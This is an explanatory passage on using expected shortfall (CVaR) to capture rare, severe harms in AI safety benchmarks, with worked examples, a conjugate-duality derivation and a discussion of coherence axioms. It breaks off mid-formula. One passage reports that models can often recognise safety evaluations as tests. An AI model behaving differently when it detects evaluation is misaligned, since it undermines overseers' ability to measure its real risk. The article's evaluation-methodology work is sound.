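# Expected shortfall as a measure of rare, severe harm in AI safety evaluations

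## How safety benchmarks average harm, and what an average can hide

Expected shortfall is the average of the worst outcomes in a distribution, such as the worst 5%. Researchers studying bank and insurance risk developed it around 2000 as an alternative to value at risk, which gives only the loss at which the worst 5% begins. It is often called conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

Expected shortfall is now also used in research on evaluating AI systems. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses it as the main metric for comparing eleven large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) covers how to estimate it efficiently for language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Both papers are motivated by the concern that average performance can conceal the failures that matter most. How far that concern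 is justified depends on how evaluators calculate the average.

### From prompts to a single number

A safety benchmark starts with a set of prompts, many of them requests for harmful help. Evaluators run each prompt through the model and record one or more outputs. A judge, more often another model than a person, then decides how harmful each output is. The evaluators combine these judgments into one number, usually an average.

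AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is typical. Its prompts cover 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and a group of specialised models labels each response as violating or not violating a written standard (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). The score is the share of responses labelled as violating. A system earns the top grade, "Excellent", if its score is no higher than 0.1%.

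AI developers publish similar figures when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It reports a "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. The rate was 94.67% for the model on its own and 99.53% on the company's chat service, where the model also receives standing safety instructions. The corresponding failure rates are 5.33% and 0.47%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate" in much the same way.

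Such documents contain more than averages. Anthropic assesses the risk from chemical and biological weapons separately, against thresholds specific to that risk. OpenAI includes a test that the model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attacks. For most types of harmful request, however, they report a rate.

### Ten harm scores

A failure rate counts each output as either a pass or a fail. More generally, the judge can give every output a harm score, H, with larger numbers for worse outputs. The value of H depends on chance, because evaluators draw their prompts from a much larger pool and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. H is therefore a random variable, and its distribution gives the probability of each score.

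Take ten outputs with scores on a scale from 0 to 10, in order from mildest to worst:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 9

If these ten represent everything the model does, a score of 0 has probability 0.5, a score of 1 has probability 0.2, and scores of 2, 3 and 9 have probability 0.1 each. The mean harm is the sum of the scores divided by ten, or 16/10 = 1.6.

For the same list, the quantile function, q(u), gives the smallest score that at least a fraction u of the outputs do not exceed. Half of the outputs score 0, so q(0.5) = 0. Eight in ten score 2 or less, so q(0.8) = 2, and likewise q(0.9) = 3. For any u above 0.9, q(u) is 9, the score of the last output. As u increases from 0 to 1, q(u) goes through the scores from lowest to highest, with the severe outputs in the upper tail.

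Now compare a second model with these scores:

1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2

These also add up to 16, so the mean is again 1.6, but none is higher than 2. The expected shortfall at a tail fraction of 0.2 is the average over the worst fifth of outputs, which here means the worst two. It is 6 for the first model and 2 for the second.

A pass/fail benchmark applies a cutoff to such a list, marks each output 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure, and averages the marks. The result depends heavily on the cutoff. If a score of 3 or more counts as a failure, the first model fails 20% of the time and the second never does. If a score of 1 or more counts, the first model fails 50% of the time and the second 100%, which reverses their ranking.

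### Five ways to miss a catastrophe

A benchmark of this kind can miss a rare catastrophic output for at least five reasons, and each needs its own remedy.

Pass/fail scoring can discard severity before anyone computes an average. If scores of 3 or more count as failures in the first list, changing the 9 to a 3 leaves the failure rate at 20%, although the mean of the original scores drops from 1.6 to 1.0. Pass/fail scoring is widespread. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to draw harmful outputs from a model. Of these, 66 report a success rate for the attacks and only 21 report harm scores.

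Without the standing instructions, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost two percentage points below an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, but Anthropic flagged them for their procedural detail because it grades conservatively to catch a wider variety of failures. That choice is defensible for finding problems, but it also means that a harm-reduction tip and a complete plan for an attack each add one failure to the rate. Ghosh and colleagues list a graded scale as a possible improvement to AILuminate, and a few newer evaluations already record severity alongside frequency.

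A small test sample can also miss rare failures entirely. Suppose a model produces a catastrophic output once in a million queries and answers a million queries a day. The expected number of catastrophic outputs is then 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 per day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives this calculation in a footnote but conflates the expected number with the chance of at least one such output. If the queries are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, because some days bring two or more failures and others none. Evaluators who test 1,000 outputs before release have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing the failure.

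These orders of magnitude are realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, the one-in-a-million failure would occur about a thousand times daily.

Angell and colleagues also measured what testing one answer per prompt misses. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without using any tricks to get around safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B went from 1.6% to 63.9%. A model can therefore look safe on a request only because it was sampled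 too few times. The larger figures are not rates of harm, because any request with a nonzero chance of a harmful answer will eventually produce one.

More sampling helps little if the test prompts don't resemble real queries. Jones and colleagues treat this mismatch as distinct from the difference in scale, and there is good evidence that it matters. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI name three weaknesses of the usual evaluations: they cover too little, their prompts are unrepresentative, and models can often recognise them as tests. The researchers instead took real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. They then checked whether this method correctly predicted which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. For kinds whose frequency changed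 by a factor of at least 1.5, and for which both methods gave a prediction, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time. OpenAI's standard set of challenging prompts got it right 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Williams and colleagues still regard difficult prompts as crucial for stress-testing. Automated red teaming goes further and searches for the prompts that make the model fail worst. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the results then no longer indicate how probable those failures are under any independently chosen set of prompts. Replaying real conversations keeps that information but is again limited by sample size. The OpenAI researchers set their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic, which is thirty times as frequent as one in a million.

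Even when a catastrophic output turns up in the sample, the judge may miss it. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same 2,080 outputs. One of the researchers labelled half of these by hand and found 48 harmful ones. A widely used classifier from the HarmBench benchmark missed 21 of the 48, and OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35. The eight judges split on only 112 of the 1,040 hand-labelled outputs, but those included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. Because the labels come from one annotator, the exact counts deserve some caution. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. On the same set of five-point judgments, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% when only the top score did.

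A judge can also recognise an output as harmful and still understate the harm, because every scale has a maximum. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A convincing phishing email and a workable recipe for a nerve agent could both receive a 1, and no statistic computed from the scores could then distinguish them.

Averaging itself can hide a rare catastrophe. Suppose harm is scored from 0 to 100 and a one-in-a-million catastrophe scores 100. It adds 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001 to the mean harm. A trivial fault that scores 1 and affects 1% of outputs adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. A developer who halves the trivial fault therefore improves the mean fifty times more than one who eliminates the catastrophe. The mean counts the catastrophe in exact proportion to its probability and score, but the contribution is too small for anyone to notice in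 a published figure. Abhishek and colleagues object to evaluations that rest on mean scores because of this dilution.

Of the five problems, a different summary statistic directly addresses only dilution. Expected shortfall replaces only the last step of the benchmark, so it works with the scores the judge has already given to the sampled outputs. If the nerve-agent recipe never came up, or the judge scored it as harmless, averaging the worst 5% of the scores will not reveal it. If every score is a 0 or a 1, the worst 5% carries no information about severity. Adopting expected shortfall might indirectly push evaluators towards graded scores and larger samples, because it offers little without them. The case for the measure therefore depends on how much more it reveals than the ordinary average when a catastrophic output is in the sample and has a score that reflects its severity.

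## Expected shortfall and its conjugate form

The worst fifth of ten outputs is easy to average because it is exactly two outputs. In real benchmarks, most outputs share the lowest score, the rest take only a few values, and the cutoff for the worst 5% often falls within a group of equal scores. An exact definition of expected shortfall has to handle such ties.

Let H be the harm score, q(u) its quantile function and t the tail fraction, a number between 0 and 1. Expected shortfall is the average of q(u) over the top stretch of length t:

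ES(t) = (1/t) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − t to 1

For the ten scores from before (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 9) and t = 0.2, expected shortfall is (0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 9)/0.2 = 6, the average of the worst two. The value at risk is q(1 − t), here q(0.8) = 2. At t = 1, expected shortfall averages over every output, so it equals the mean, 1.6. As t shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst possible score, 9. Many papers state 1 − t instead of t, so a "95% expected shortfall" has t = 0.05.

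The measure has several names because several people introduced it at about the same time. According to Rockafellar and Royset (2012), in *Random Variables, Monotone Relations and Convex Analysis*, Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced it as conditional value-at-risk in a 1999 working paper, and Acerbi independently introduced the integral above as expected shortfall. Researchers soon realised that the two were the same. Rockafellar and Royset prefer "superquantile", which has no connection to finance. Pichler (2012), in *Spectral Risk Measures, With Adaptions For Stochastic Optimization*, uses "average value-at-risk". This name describes the formula best, because the integral averages the value at risk over every level from 1 − t upwards.

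### When equal scores straddle the cutoff

Expected shortfall is the mean of all scores at or above the value at risk when the distribution is continuous. This description is a common shorthand, but it is incorrect when many outputs have a score exactly equal to the value at risk.

For the same ten scores with t = 0.4, the worst four are 9, 3, 2 and one of the two 1s, and their average is 15/4 = 3.75. The value at risk is q(0.6) = 1. The mean of all scores at or above 1 includes both 1s and is 16/5 = 3.2. The mean of the scores strictly above 1 excludes both and is 14/3, or about 4.67. Only the integral counts the right share of the probability at 1. It starts at u = 0.6, and q(u) equals 1 up to u = 0.7, so it includes half of that probability.

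Rockafellar and Royset call this splitting the probability atom. They give the tail its own distribution function, max(0, F(x) − (1 − t))/t, where F(x) is the probability that H is at most x. Expected shortfall is the mean of that distribution. The talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes it as a weighted average of the value at risk and the mean of the scores strictly above it. In the example, the lump accounts for 0.1 of the tail's total probability of 0.4, so the value at risk has a weight of 0.25 and expected shortfall is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4.67 = 3.75.

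On a safety benchmark, the largest lump of probability is usually at zero, and there the shorthand fails badly. Suppose t = 0.05 and a model's outputs score 10 with probability 4.9% and 0 otherwise. The value at risk is 0 and every output scores at least 0, so the shorthand gives the ordinary mean, 0.49. If the failure rate rises to 5.1%, the value at risk and the shorthand both jump to 10. This rise of 0.2 percentage points multiplies the reported figure by about twenty, while the exact expected shortfall only goes from 9.8 to 10. Averaging only the scores strictly above the value at risk is no better, because the result is 10 at the lower failure rate and undefined at the higher one, where no score exceeds the value at risk.

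Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2002), in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, also write that the conditional mean helps to explain the measure but "cannot serve as a definition", because a score that cuts off exactly the required fraction may not exist. They instead define the measure using the integral of the quantile function, which they show is a convex conjugate.

### Deriving the conjugate

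A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. The convex conjugate of such a function f is the function f* whose value at p is the largest value of px − f(x) over all x. Using a conjugate to get expected shortfall from a harm distribution requires a suitable f.

Start from the distribution function F(x), the probability of a score of at most x, and let f(x) be the area under it to the left of x. This area has a simple meaning. A single output with score h counts towards F at every level from h upwards. By the time the area has reached x, that output has contributed x − h if h lies below x, and nothing otherwise. Averaging over outputs gives

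f(x) = E[max(0, x − H)]

where E stands for the mean. So f(x) is the average margin by which scores fall below x, with scores above x counting as zero. Its slope at x is F(x), which never decreases, and so f is convex.

For a fixed p between 0 and 1, the slope of px − f(x) with respect to x is p − F(x). This slope is positive while F(x) is below p and negative once F(x) is above p, so px − f(x) reaches its maximum at the quantile x = q(p).

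The value at the maximum takes one more step. If u is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, then q(u) has the same distribution as H. The function f(x) is therefore the integral of max(0, x − q(u)) over u from 0 to 1. Leaving out the part of the integral from p to 1 can only lower it, because the integrand is never negative. Replacing max(0, x − q(u)) by x − q(u) on the remaining part can only lower it further. What remains is px minus the integral of q from 0 to p, so for every x

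px − f(x) ≤ ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to p

At x = q(p) neither step loses anything. Below p, q(u) is at most q(p), so the replacement changes nothing, and above p the integrand was zero already. The bound is therefore reached, and

f*(p) = ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to p

The argument does not require F to be continuous, so it also holds when individual scores have positive probability. It requires a finite mean, which any harm scale with a minimum and a maximum guarantees.

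The integral of q over the whole range from 0 to 1 is the mean, E[H]. Splitting it at 1 − t gives E[H] = f*(1 − t) + t × ES(t), or

ES(t) = (E[H] − f*(1 − t))/t

Here f*(1 − t) is the part of the mean that comes from the mildest outputs. Subtracting it from the mean leaves the part from the worst outputs, and dividing that by t gives their average.

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński proved that f and f* are conjugates while studying stochastic dominance, a way of ranking uncertain prospects on which all risk-averse decision-makers can agree. They worked with gains, where the bad tail is the lower one, so the integral from 0 to p covers it without any subtraction. Rockafellar and Royset adapted the result to losses by starting from E[max(x, H)], which equals f(x) + E[H]. Its conjugate at 1 − t is −t × ES(t), so dividing by −t gives expected shortfall, again without subtraction.

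For the ten scores, f is zero up to x = 0. Its graph then has slope 0.5 up to x = 1, 0.7 up to x = 2, 0.8 up to x = 3 and 0.9 up to x = 9, the worst score. Beyond that, the slope is 1 and the graph follows the line y = x − 1.6, where 1.6 is the mean score.

The line with slope 0.6, which is 1 − t for t = 0.4, that touches the graph from below is 0.6x − 0.1. It touches at the corner at x = 1, which is the quantile q(0.6). It crosses the vertical axis at −0.1, and reversing the sign gives f*(0.6) = 0.1. It meets the line x − 1.6 at x = 3.75, the expected shortfall, and crosses the horizontal axis at x = 1/6, the mean of the mildest 60% of outputs. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński mark the last two intersections in their diagram.

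A lump of probability at a single value appears as a corner in the graph. At x = 1 the slope jumps from 0.5 to 0.7, so a supporting line with any slope t between those values touches the graph at that corner. As t increases over this range, the line tilts around the corner and the value at risk, which is the t-quantile, stays at 1. The point where the line crosses x − 1.6 moves continuously, so expected shortfall varies continuously with t even where the value at risk stays constant or jumps.

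### Computing it as a minimum

The conjugate is a maximum, and expected shortfall contains it with a minus sign. Writing the maximum out turns expected shortfall into a minimum:

ES(t) = minimum over x of (E[H] − (1 − t)x + f(x))/t

The numerator can be rearranged as tx + (E[H] − x + f(x)). For any single score h, h − x + max(0, x − h) equals max(0, h − x), so the part in brackets is the average amount by which scores exceed x. This gives

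ES(t) = minimum over x of x + E[max(0, H − x)]/t

This formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000). Pichler also credits a paper by Pflug from the same year, where Pichler says the formula was "brought to beauty". Textbooks usually present the formula first and then verify it, but Rockafellar and Royset explain that it was discovered by working out the conjugate.

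The minimum falls at the value at risk because raising x stops reducing the sum at that point. The second term weights each point of harm above the threshold x by 1/t. Raising x by a small amount therefore adds that amount to the first term and subtracts P(H > x)/t times as much from the second. The sum decreases as long as more than a fraction t of outputs have harm above x, and stops decreasing once x reaches the quantile q(1 − t).

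The table gives the calculation for the ten scores at t = 0.4. Checking x at the scores is enough, because both expressions are straight lines between scores.

| x | F(x) | f(x) | 0.6x − f(x) | E[max(0, H − x)] | x + E[max(0, H − x)]/0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 4.50 |
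| 9 | 1.0 | 7.4 | −2.0 | 0 | 9.00 |

The largest value in the fourth column is 0.1, at x = 1, so the conjugate form gives (1.6 − 0.1)/0.4 = 3.75. The smallest value in the last column is also 3.75, again at x = 1. The integral of the quantile function from 0.6 to 1 is 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 9) = 1.5, and dividing this by 0.4 gives 3.75 as well.

At t = 0.2, every x from 2 to 3 gives the minimum of 6, because exactly a fifth of the outputs score above any threshold from 2 up to just below 3. Every x in that interval is a legitimate value at risk, but there is only one expected shortfall.

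For a fixed list of scores, sorting the list and averaging the top is quicker than using this formula. The formula is useful when the scores depend on something that can still change, such as the settings of a system or, in finance, the composition of a portfolio, because one can then minimise over x and the settings together. With n sampled outputs, each term max(0, H − x) becomes an extra variable that must be at least 0 and at least H − x. If the scores depend linearly on the settings, the problem becomes a linear programme, for which fast standard methods exist. The same calculation also yields the value at risk, as Rockafellar and Uryasev emphasise, but minimising the value at risk itself is much harder because no comparable formula exists for it. Their *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, published two years later, extends the theory to lumpy distributions. They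 note that such distributions are common because so many models rest on scenarios and finite samples, and benchmark scores also have lumpy distributions.

Any value of x in the formula gives an upper bound on expected shortfall, so an error in the estimated value at risk can only make the result too high. In the table, for example, using x = 2 instead of x = 1 gives 4.00 instead of 3.75.

The other consequence is that the expected shortfall of a benchmark with several hazard categories, unlike its mean, is not generally the weighted average of the category figures. Suppose half of the prompts belong to a category in which 20% of outputs score 10 and the rest score 0, and the other half to a category in which every output scores 0. At t = 0.1 the category figures are 10 and 0, which average to 5. In the pooled outputs, 10% score 10, so the expected shortfall of the whole benchmark is 10. The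 pooled figure can never be lower than the weighted average of the category figures, because using one threshold x for all categories can't give a lower value than choosing the minimizing threshold for each. An evaluator who averages category figures may therefore understate the benchmark's expected shortfall.

### No new information

The conjugate f* contains the same information about the data as f, because taking the conjugate twice returns the original function. The slope of f is the distribution function and the slope of f* is the quantile function, and each of those also determines the other. All four describe the same harm distribution, so convex analysis cannot distinguish two models whose harm scores have identical distributions.

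Guan, Jiao and Wang (2022), in *A reverse ES (CVaR) optimization formula*, give a striking example of this symmetry. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula obtains expected shortfall from the average excess over a threshold. They obtain the average excess from expected shortfall:

E[max(0, H − x)] = maximum over s between 0 and 1 of s × (ES(s) − x)

This follows from applying the conjugate a second time. The maximum occurs when s is the fraction of outputs that score above x. For the ten scores and x = 2, that fraction is 0.2 and the formula gives 0.2 × (6 − 2) = 0.8, as in the table. At s = 0.1 the expression is 0.1 × (9 − 2) = 0.7, and at s = 0.4 it is also 0.7.

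Expected shortfall at every tail fraction therefore determines the entire distribution. For the ten scores, t × ES(t) is 0.9 at t = 0.1, 1.2 at 0.2, 1.4 at 0.3, 1.5 at 0.4 and 1.6 from 0.5 onwards. Dividing each increase by 0.1 recovers the scores from largest to smallest: 9, 3, 2, 1, 1 and five zeros. Rockafellar and Royset prove this in general.

A developer who publishes expected shortfall at only one value of t gives far less information than one who publishes the full list of scores or the curve of ES(t). For example, replacing the 3 and the 9 with two 6s makes the worst output much milder but leaves both the mean and ES(0.2) unchanged.

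The conjugate form still has other advantages. It handles lumps of probability exactly, without a special rule for ties. It expresses expected shortfall through convex functions, which makes minimisation tractable. It also lets us read the tail average as an ordinary average under changed probabilities.

### Expected shortfall as a worst-case mean

Suppose we change the probabilities of the outcomes. We can lower any probability, even to zero, but we can't raise any to more than 1/t times its original value, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. ES(t) is the largest mean harm we can produce this way.

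For the ten scores at t = 0.4, each probability can grow by a factor of at most 2.5. The mean rises most if we start with the worst score and work downwards. The scores 9, 3 and 2 each go from probability 0.1 to 0.25, for a total of 0.75. The score of 1 goes from 0.2 to the remaining 0.25, and the zeros get none. The new mean is 0.25 × (9 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 3.75.

No permitted reweighting can raise the mean score above ES(t). For any x, every score H is at most x + max(0, H − x), so the reweighted mean is at most x plus the reweighted mean of max(0, H − x). Because a permitted reweighting multiplies each outcome's probability by at most 1/t, the reweighted mean of max(0, H − x) is at most E[max(0, H − x)]/t. The reweighted mean score is therefore at most x + E[max(0, H − x)]/t, the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, for every x. The minimum of this expression over x is ES(t), and the reweighting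 that gives as much weight as allowed to each outcome in turn, starting with the worst, attains it.

This is a separate duality from the one between f and f*, which held the distribution fixed and used the conjugate to convert scores into probabilities. Expected shortfall is now the convex function, and its argument is the whole random variable H. Pichler describes its conjugate, which takes a set of weights on the outcomes and is zero for permitted weights and infinite for all others. Taking the conjugate again gives the largest weighted mean of H over the permitted weights.

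Herdegen and Munari (2023), in *An elementary proof of the dual representation of Expected Shortfall*, report that a March 2000 preprint by Delbaen contained a closely related theorem for distributions on spaces without atoms. To their knowledge, the first complete derivation for expected shortfall appeared in Föllmer and Schied's 2002 textbook. Herdegen and Munari's proof needs only basic properties of quantiles. It yields subadditivity as a by-product, meaning that the expected shortfall of a sum is never more than the sum of the expected shortfalls.

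In safety evaluations, the reweighting form partly addresses the difference between test prompts and real queries. Suppose questions about chemical weapons make up 0.5% of a test set but 20% of queries in actual use, making them 40 times as common. If the model answers each kind of question as it did in the test, its mean harm in use can't exceed ES(t) for any t up to 1/40, or 0.025. Evaluators don't need to know in advance which topic will become more common. With t = 0.01, the guarantee covers every change in which no outcome becomes more than 100 times as common. The ordinary mean gives no such guarantee because it corresponds to t = 1, which allows no outcome to become more common.

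However, the guarantee often overstates how much harm a change in prompts could cause. Expected shortfall reweights outputs, which depend on chance as well as on the prompt. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of giving a response with a harm score of 10, whatever the prompt, and that its other responses score 0. Its expected shortfall at t = 0.01 is 10, but no change in the mix of prompts could raise its mean harm above 0.1, because every prompt carries the same risk. If changes in the prompts are the only concern, the appropriate figure is the expected shortfall of the mean harm per prompt. Estimating that requires several outputs for each prompt, which many benchmarks don't collect.

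The guarantee may be too weak against deliberate misuse. An attacker who discovers a prompt that works will send only that prompt. If such prompts made up one in a million of the test distribution, they are a million times as common in the attacker's traffic. Covering this case would require t = 0.000001, so an evaluator would have to estimate the average harm of the worst millionth of outputs.

Reweighting also cannot give probability to an outcome that had none, because it only multiplies existing probabilities. For any t, the guarantee therefore does not cover attack methods that the test distribution excludes entirely.

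The same applies to outputs that could have occurred but are missing from the sample. With 1,000 sampled outputs and t = 0.01, the estimate averages the ten worst, which raises the weight of each from 1/1,000 to 1/10. The exact expected shortfall allows for a one-in-a-million catastrophe becoming as common as one in 10,000, but an estimate from a sample without the catastrophe gives it a weight of zero. The claim that expected shortfall protects against shifts of up to a factor of 100 therefore applies to the true distribution, and a sample can support it only for the kinds of failure it contains.

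The guarantee is broader if the scores themselves can move, as well as their probabilities. Guan and colleagues use a version based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores in one distribution must move to turn it into another. If the scores may move by up to δ points on average, the largest possible expected shortfall is ES(t) + δ/t. This bound allows for scores that never appeared in the data. On a scale with a fixed maximum, it may overstate the worst case because some of the movement would go past the end of the scale.

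Someone has to choose δ, and the result is very sensitive to that choice. At t = 0.01, moving scores by an average of 0.05 points can raise expected shortfall by 5. Rockafellar and Royset prove a matching bound for two sets of scores given to the same outputs. They show that the expected shortfalls differ by at most the average difference between the scores, divided by t. If two judges disagree by 0.05 points on average, their means differ by at most 0.05, but their expected shortfalls at t = 0.01 can differ by up to 5 if all of the disagreement concerns the worst 1% of outputs.

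## What coherence guarantees, and what it leaves open

In finance, much of the case for expected shortfall rests on a property called coherence. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) justified four desirable properties of a risk measure and called any measure with all four "coherent". Value at risk lacks one of them. Herdegen and Munari recount that doubts about how value at risk treats large losses and diversification led to expected shortfall. They add that expected shortfall has since replaced value at risk as the reference measure for market risk in Basel III, the international banking rules, and that Swiss insurers use it to calculate their required capital.

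Safety evaluators start from a different position, because the figure they would be replacing is usually a mean.

### The four axioms in harm scores

Let R be a rule that assigns a number to a random harm score H. Artzner and colleagues wrote their axioms for sums of money, and the table restates them for harm scores, where larger is worse.

| Axiom | Condition | In an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | R(H₁) ≤ R(H₂) if H₁ ≤ H₂ in every case | A model that never scores worse than another does not get a higher risk figure |
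| Translation invariance | R(H + c) = R(H) + c | Adding c points to every output adds c to the risk |
| Positive homogeneity | R(kH) = k × R(H) for k ≥ 0 | Multiplying every score by k multiplies the risk by k |
| Subadditivity | R(H₁ + H₂) ≤ R(H₁) + R(H₂) | The risk of a total is at most the sum of the separate risks |

Some plausible summaries of harm violate even monotonicity. Suppose model A has a harm score of 10 on every output, while model B scores 10 on 90% of outputs and 0 on the rest. B is never worse than A, yet its mean plus two standard deviations is 9 + 2 × 3 = 15, compared with 10 for A.

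Translation invariance comes from the use of risk measures to set capital requirements. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, define the risk of a financial position as the amount of money that would make it acceptable, so a bank that holds c more in cash needs c less. An evaluation has no equivalent of cash. For harm scores, the axiom instead requires a point to represent the same amount of harm at the bottom of the scale as at the top. The axiom also conflicts with having a maximum score, since a judge can't add 2 points to an output that already scores 9 out of 10.

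Positive homogeneity applies to two kinds of change. If an evaluator converts a scale of 0 to 10 into one of 0 to 100, the axiom only requires the risk figure to change units along with the scores, which is hard to object to. But the axiom also applies when the harm itself grows. If the score counts people injured and every incident now injures ten times as many, a coherent measure rises exactly tenfold. That increase is too small for anyone who thinks an incident with 1,000 injuries is more than ten times as bad as one with 100, perhaps because the larger one overwhelms the hospitals.

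Föllmer and Weber call positive homogeneity "questionable" even in finance, because an acceptable position stays acceptable however large it becomes. Likewise, if a model passes because its benefits sufficiently offset its harms, it would still pass if both grew a thousandfold. An evaluator can avoid the problem by making scores rise faster than the number of people harmed, for example by giving 1,000 injuries fifty times the score of 100. The axiom then concerns only the units of the score again, but whoever sets the scores has to decide how much worse the larger incident is.

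### What it means to add two harms

A bank that holds two portfolios gains or loses the sum of their results. Adding harm scores for AI outputs needs more justification. A single response might reveal someone's address and also encourage people to harass them. If the judge scores privacy and harassment separately, as H₁ and H₂, then H₁ + H₂ is the total harm for that response. A chatbot and a separate web-search component might also each cause harm in the same session, and the sum is the session's total.

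These totals are correct only if the combined harm equals the sum of the separate harms. Suppose one component explains how to make a toxin and another explains where to buy the ingredients, and neither answer is much use without the other. If each scores 1 but the combination deserves a 9, subadditivity limits the risk calculated from a total of 2 and does not cover the other 7 points. *Bigger Is Not Always Safer* (Rau-Bredow, 2019) raises a related objection in finance, that bank mergers can create extra risk. The inequality for sums remains true, but evaluators who suspect such interactions have to test the components together.

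Pooling prompts from several hazard categories does not add their scores either, because each output belongs to only one category. This is why the pooled benchmark in the earlier example could have an expected shortfall of 10 when the category figures averaged 5. Subadditivity still gives an upper limit if evaluators calculate each category's figure over the whole benchmark, counting outputs from other categories as 0. In the example, the harmful category contributes a score of 10 on 10% of all outputs, so its expected shortfall at t = 0.1 is 10. The other category's is 0, and the sum equals the pooled figure.

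### How value at risk fails

Suppose a system has two independent faults. Each causes a harm of 100 in 4% of sessions and none in the others. At t = 0.05, each fault has a value at risk of 0 because it causes harm in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Neither fault occurs in 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of sessions, exactly one occurs in 7.68%, and both occur in 0.16%. The total score is therefore above 0 in 7.84% of sessions but above 100 in only 0.16%, so its value at risk is 100. The separate values at risk sum to 0, which violates subadditivity. Föllmer and Weber show that the same violation occurs for any two events that each have a probability of at most t, if the probability that at least one occurs is greater than t.

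An evaluator who checked each fault separately would therefore see no risk in either. Checking the total would not always help. The total's value at risk is 100 when the faults are independent, but it falls to 0 when they always occur together, even though coinciding faults cause larger disasters, with a harm of 200 in 4% of sessions.

Expected shortfall behaves better. For one fault, the worst 5% of sessions consists of 4% that score 100 and 1% that score 0, so the average is 0.04 × 100/0.05 = 80. For the total of two independent faults, the worst 5% consists of 0.16% that score 200 and 4.84% that score 100:

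ES(0.05) = (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2

This is well below the sum of the separate expected shortfalls, 80 + 80 = 160. The combined figure would be exactly 160 if the faults always coincided and 100 if they never did. Evaluators often test components separately and know little about how their failures are related. Adding the separate expected shortfalls gives them an upper limit that holds however the failures are related.

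The proof is short if we treat expected shortfall as the largest mean we can get by reweighting outcomes without multiplying any probability by more than 1/t. Under any such reweighting, the mean of H₁ + H₂ is the sum of the two separate means, which are at most ES(H₁) and ES(H₂). The expected shortfall of the total is therefore at most ES(H₁) + ES(H₂). It is often lower because the same reweighting has to apply to both harms, and the worst one for H₁ may not be the worst for H₂.

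### The mean and the maximum are coherent too

Expected shortfall is coherent, but so is the mean, which satisfies all four axioms and satisfies subadditivity with equality. Coherence therefore gives evaluators no reason to replace the mean with expected shortfall. The maximum, which is the worst score with any probability of occurring, is also coherent, because the worst total cannot exceed the sum of the worst scores. Coherence is an argument against value at risk. It could help to settle the debate over bank capital because, as Herdegen and Munari describe, value at risk and expected shortfall were the two main contenders.

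The proof of subadditivity works for any fixed set of permitted reweightings, so the axioms leave many measures to choose from. The mean allows only the original probabilities, the maximum allows every reweighting of outcomes that can occur, and expected shortfall comes between them, with a different set for each t. Under some technical conditions, every coherent measure is the largest mean over some set of this kind, as Föllmer and Weber explain. An evaluator who wants a coherent measure still has to choose the set, because the axioms don't determine it.

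Föllmer and Weber report one result that does single out expected shortfall. Among convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution of H, it is the smallest that never falls below the value at risk at the same t. Convexity is a weaker requirement than coherence and means that the risk of a weighted average of two harms is at most the same weighted average of their risks. The result gives a good reason to choose expected shortfall to a bank that already uses value at risk and wants to repair it with as little extra caution as possible. It is a much weaker reason for an evaluator with no interest in value at risk.

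The entropic risk measure is a convex alternative that is not coherent. Its formula is

R(H) = (1/γ) × log E[exp(γH)]

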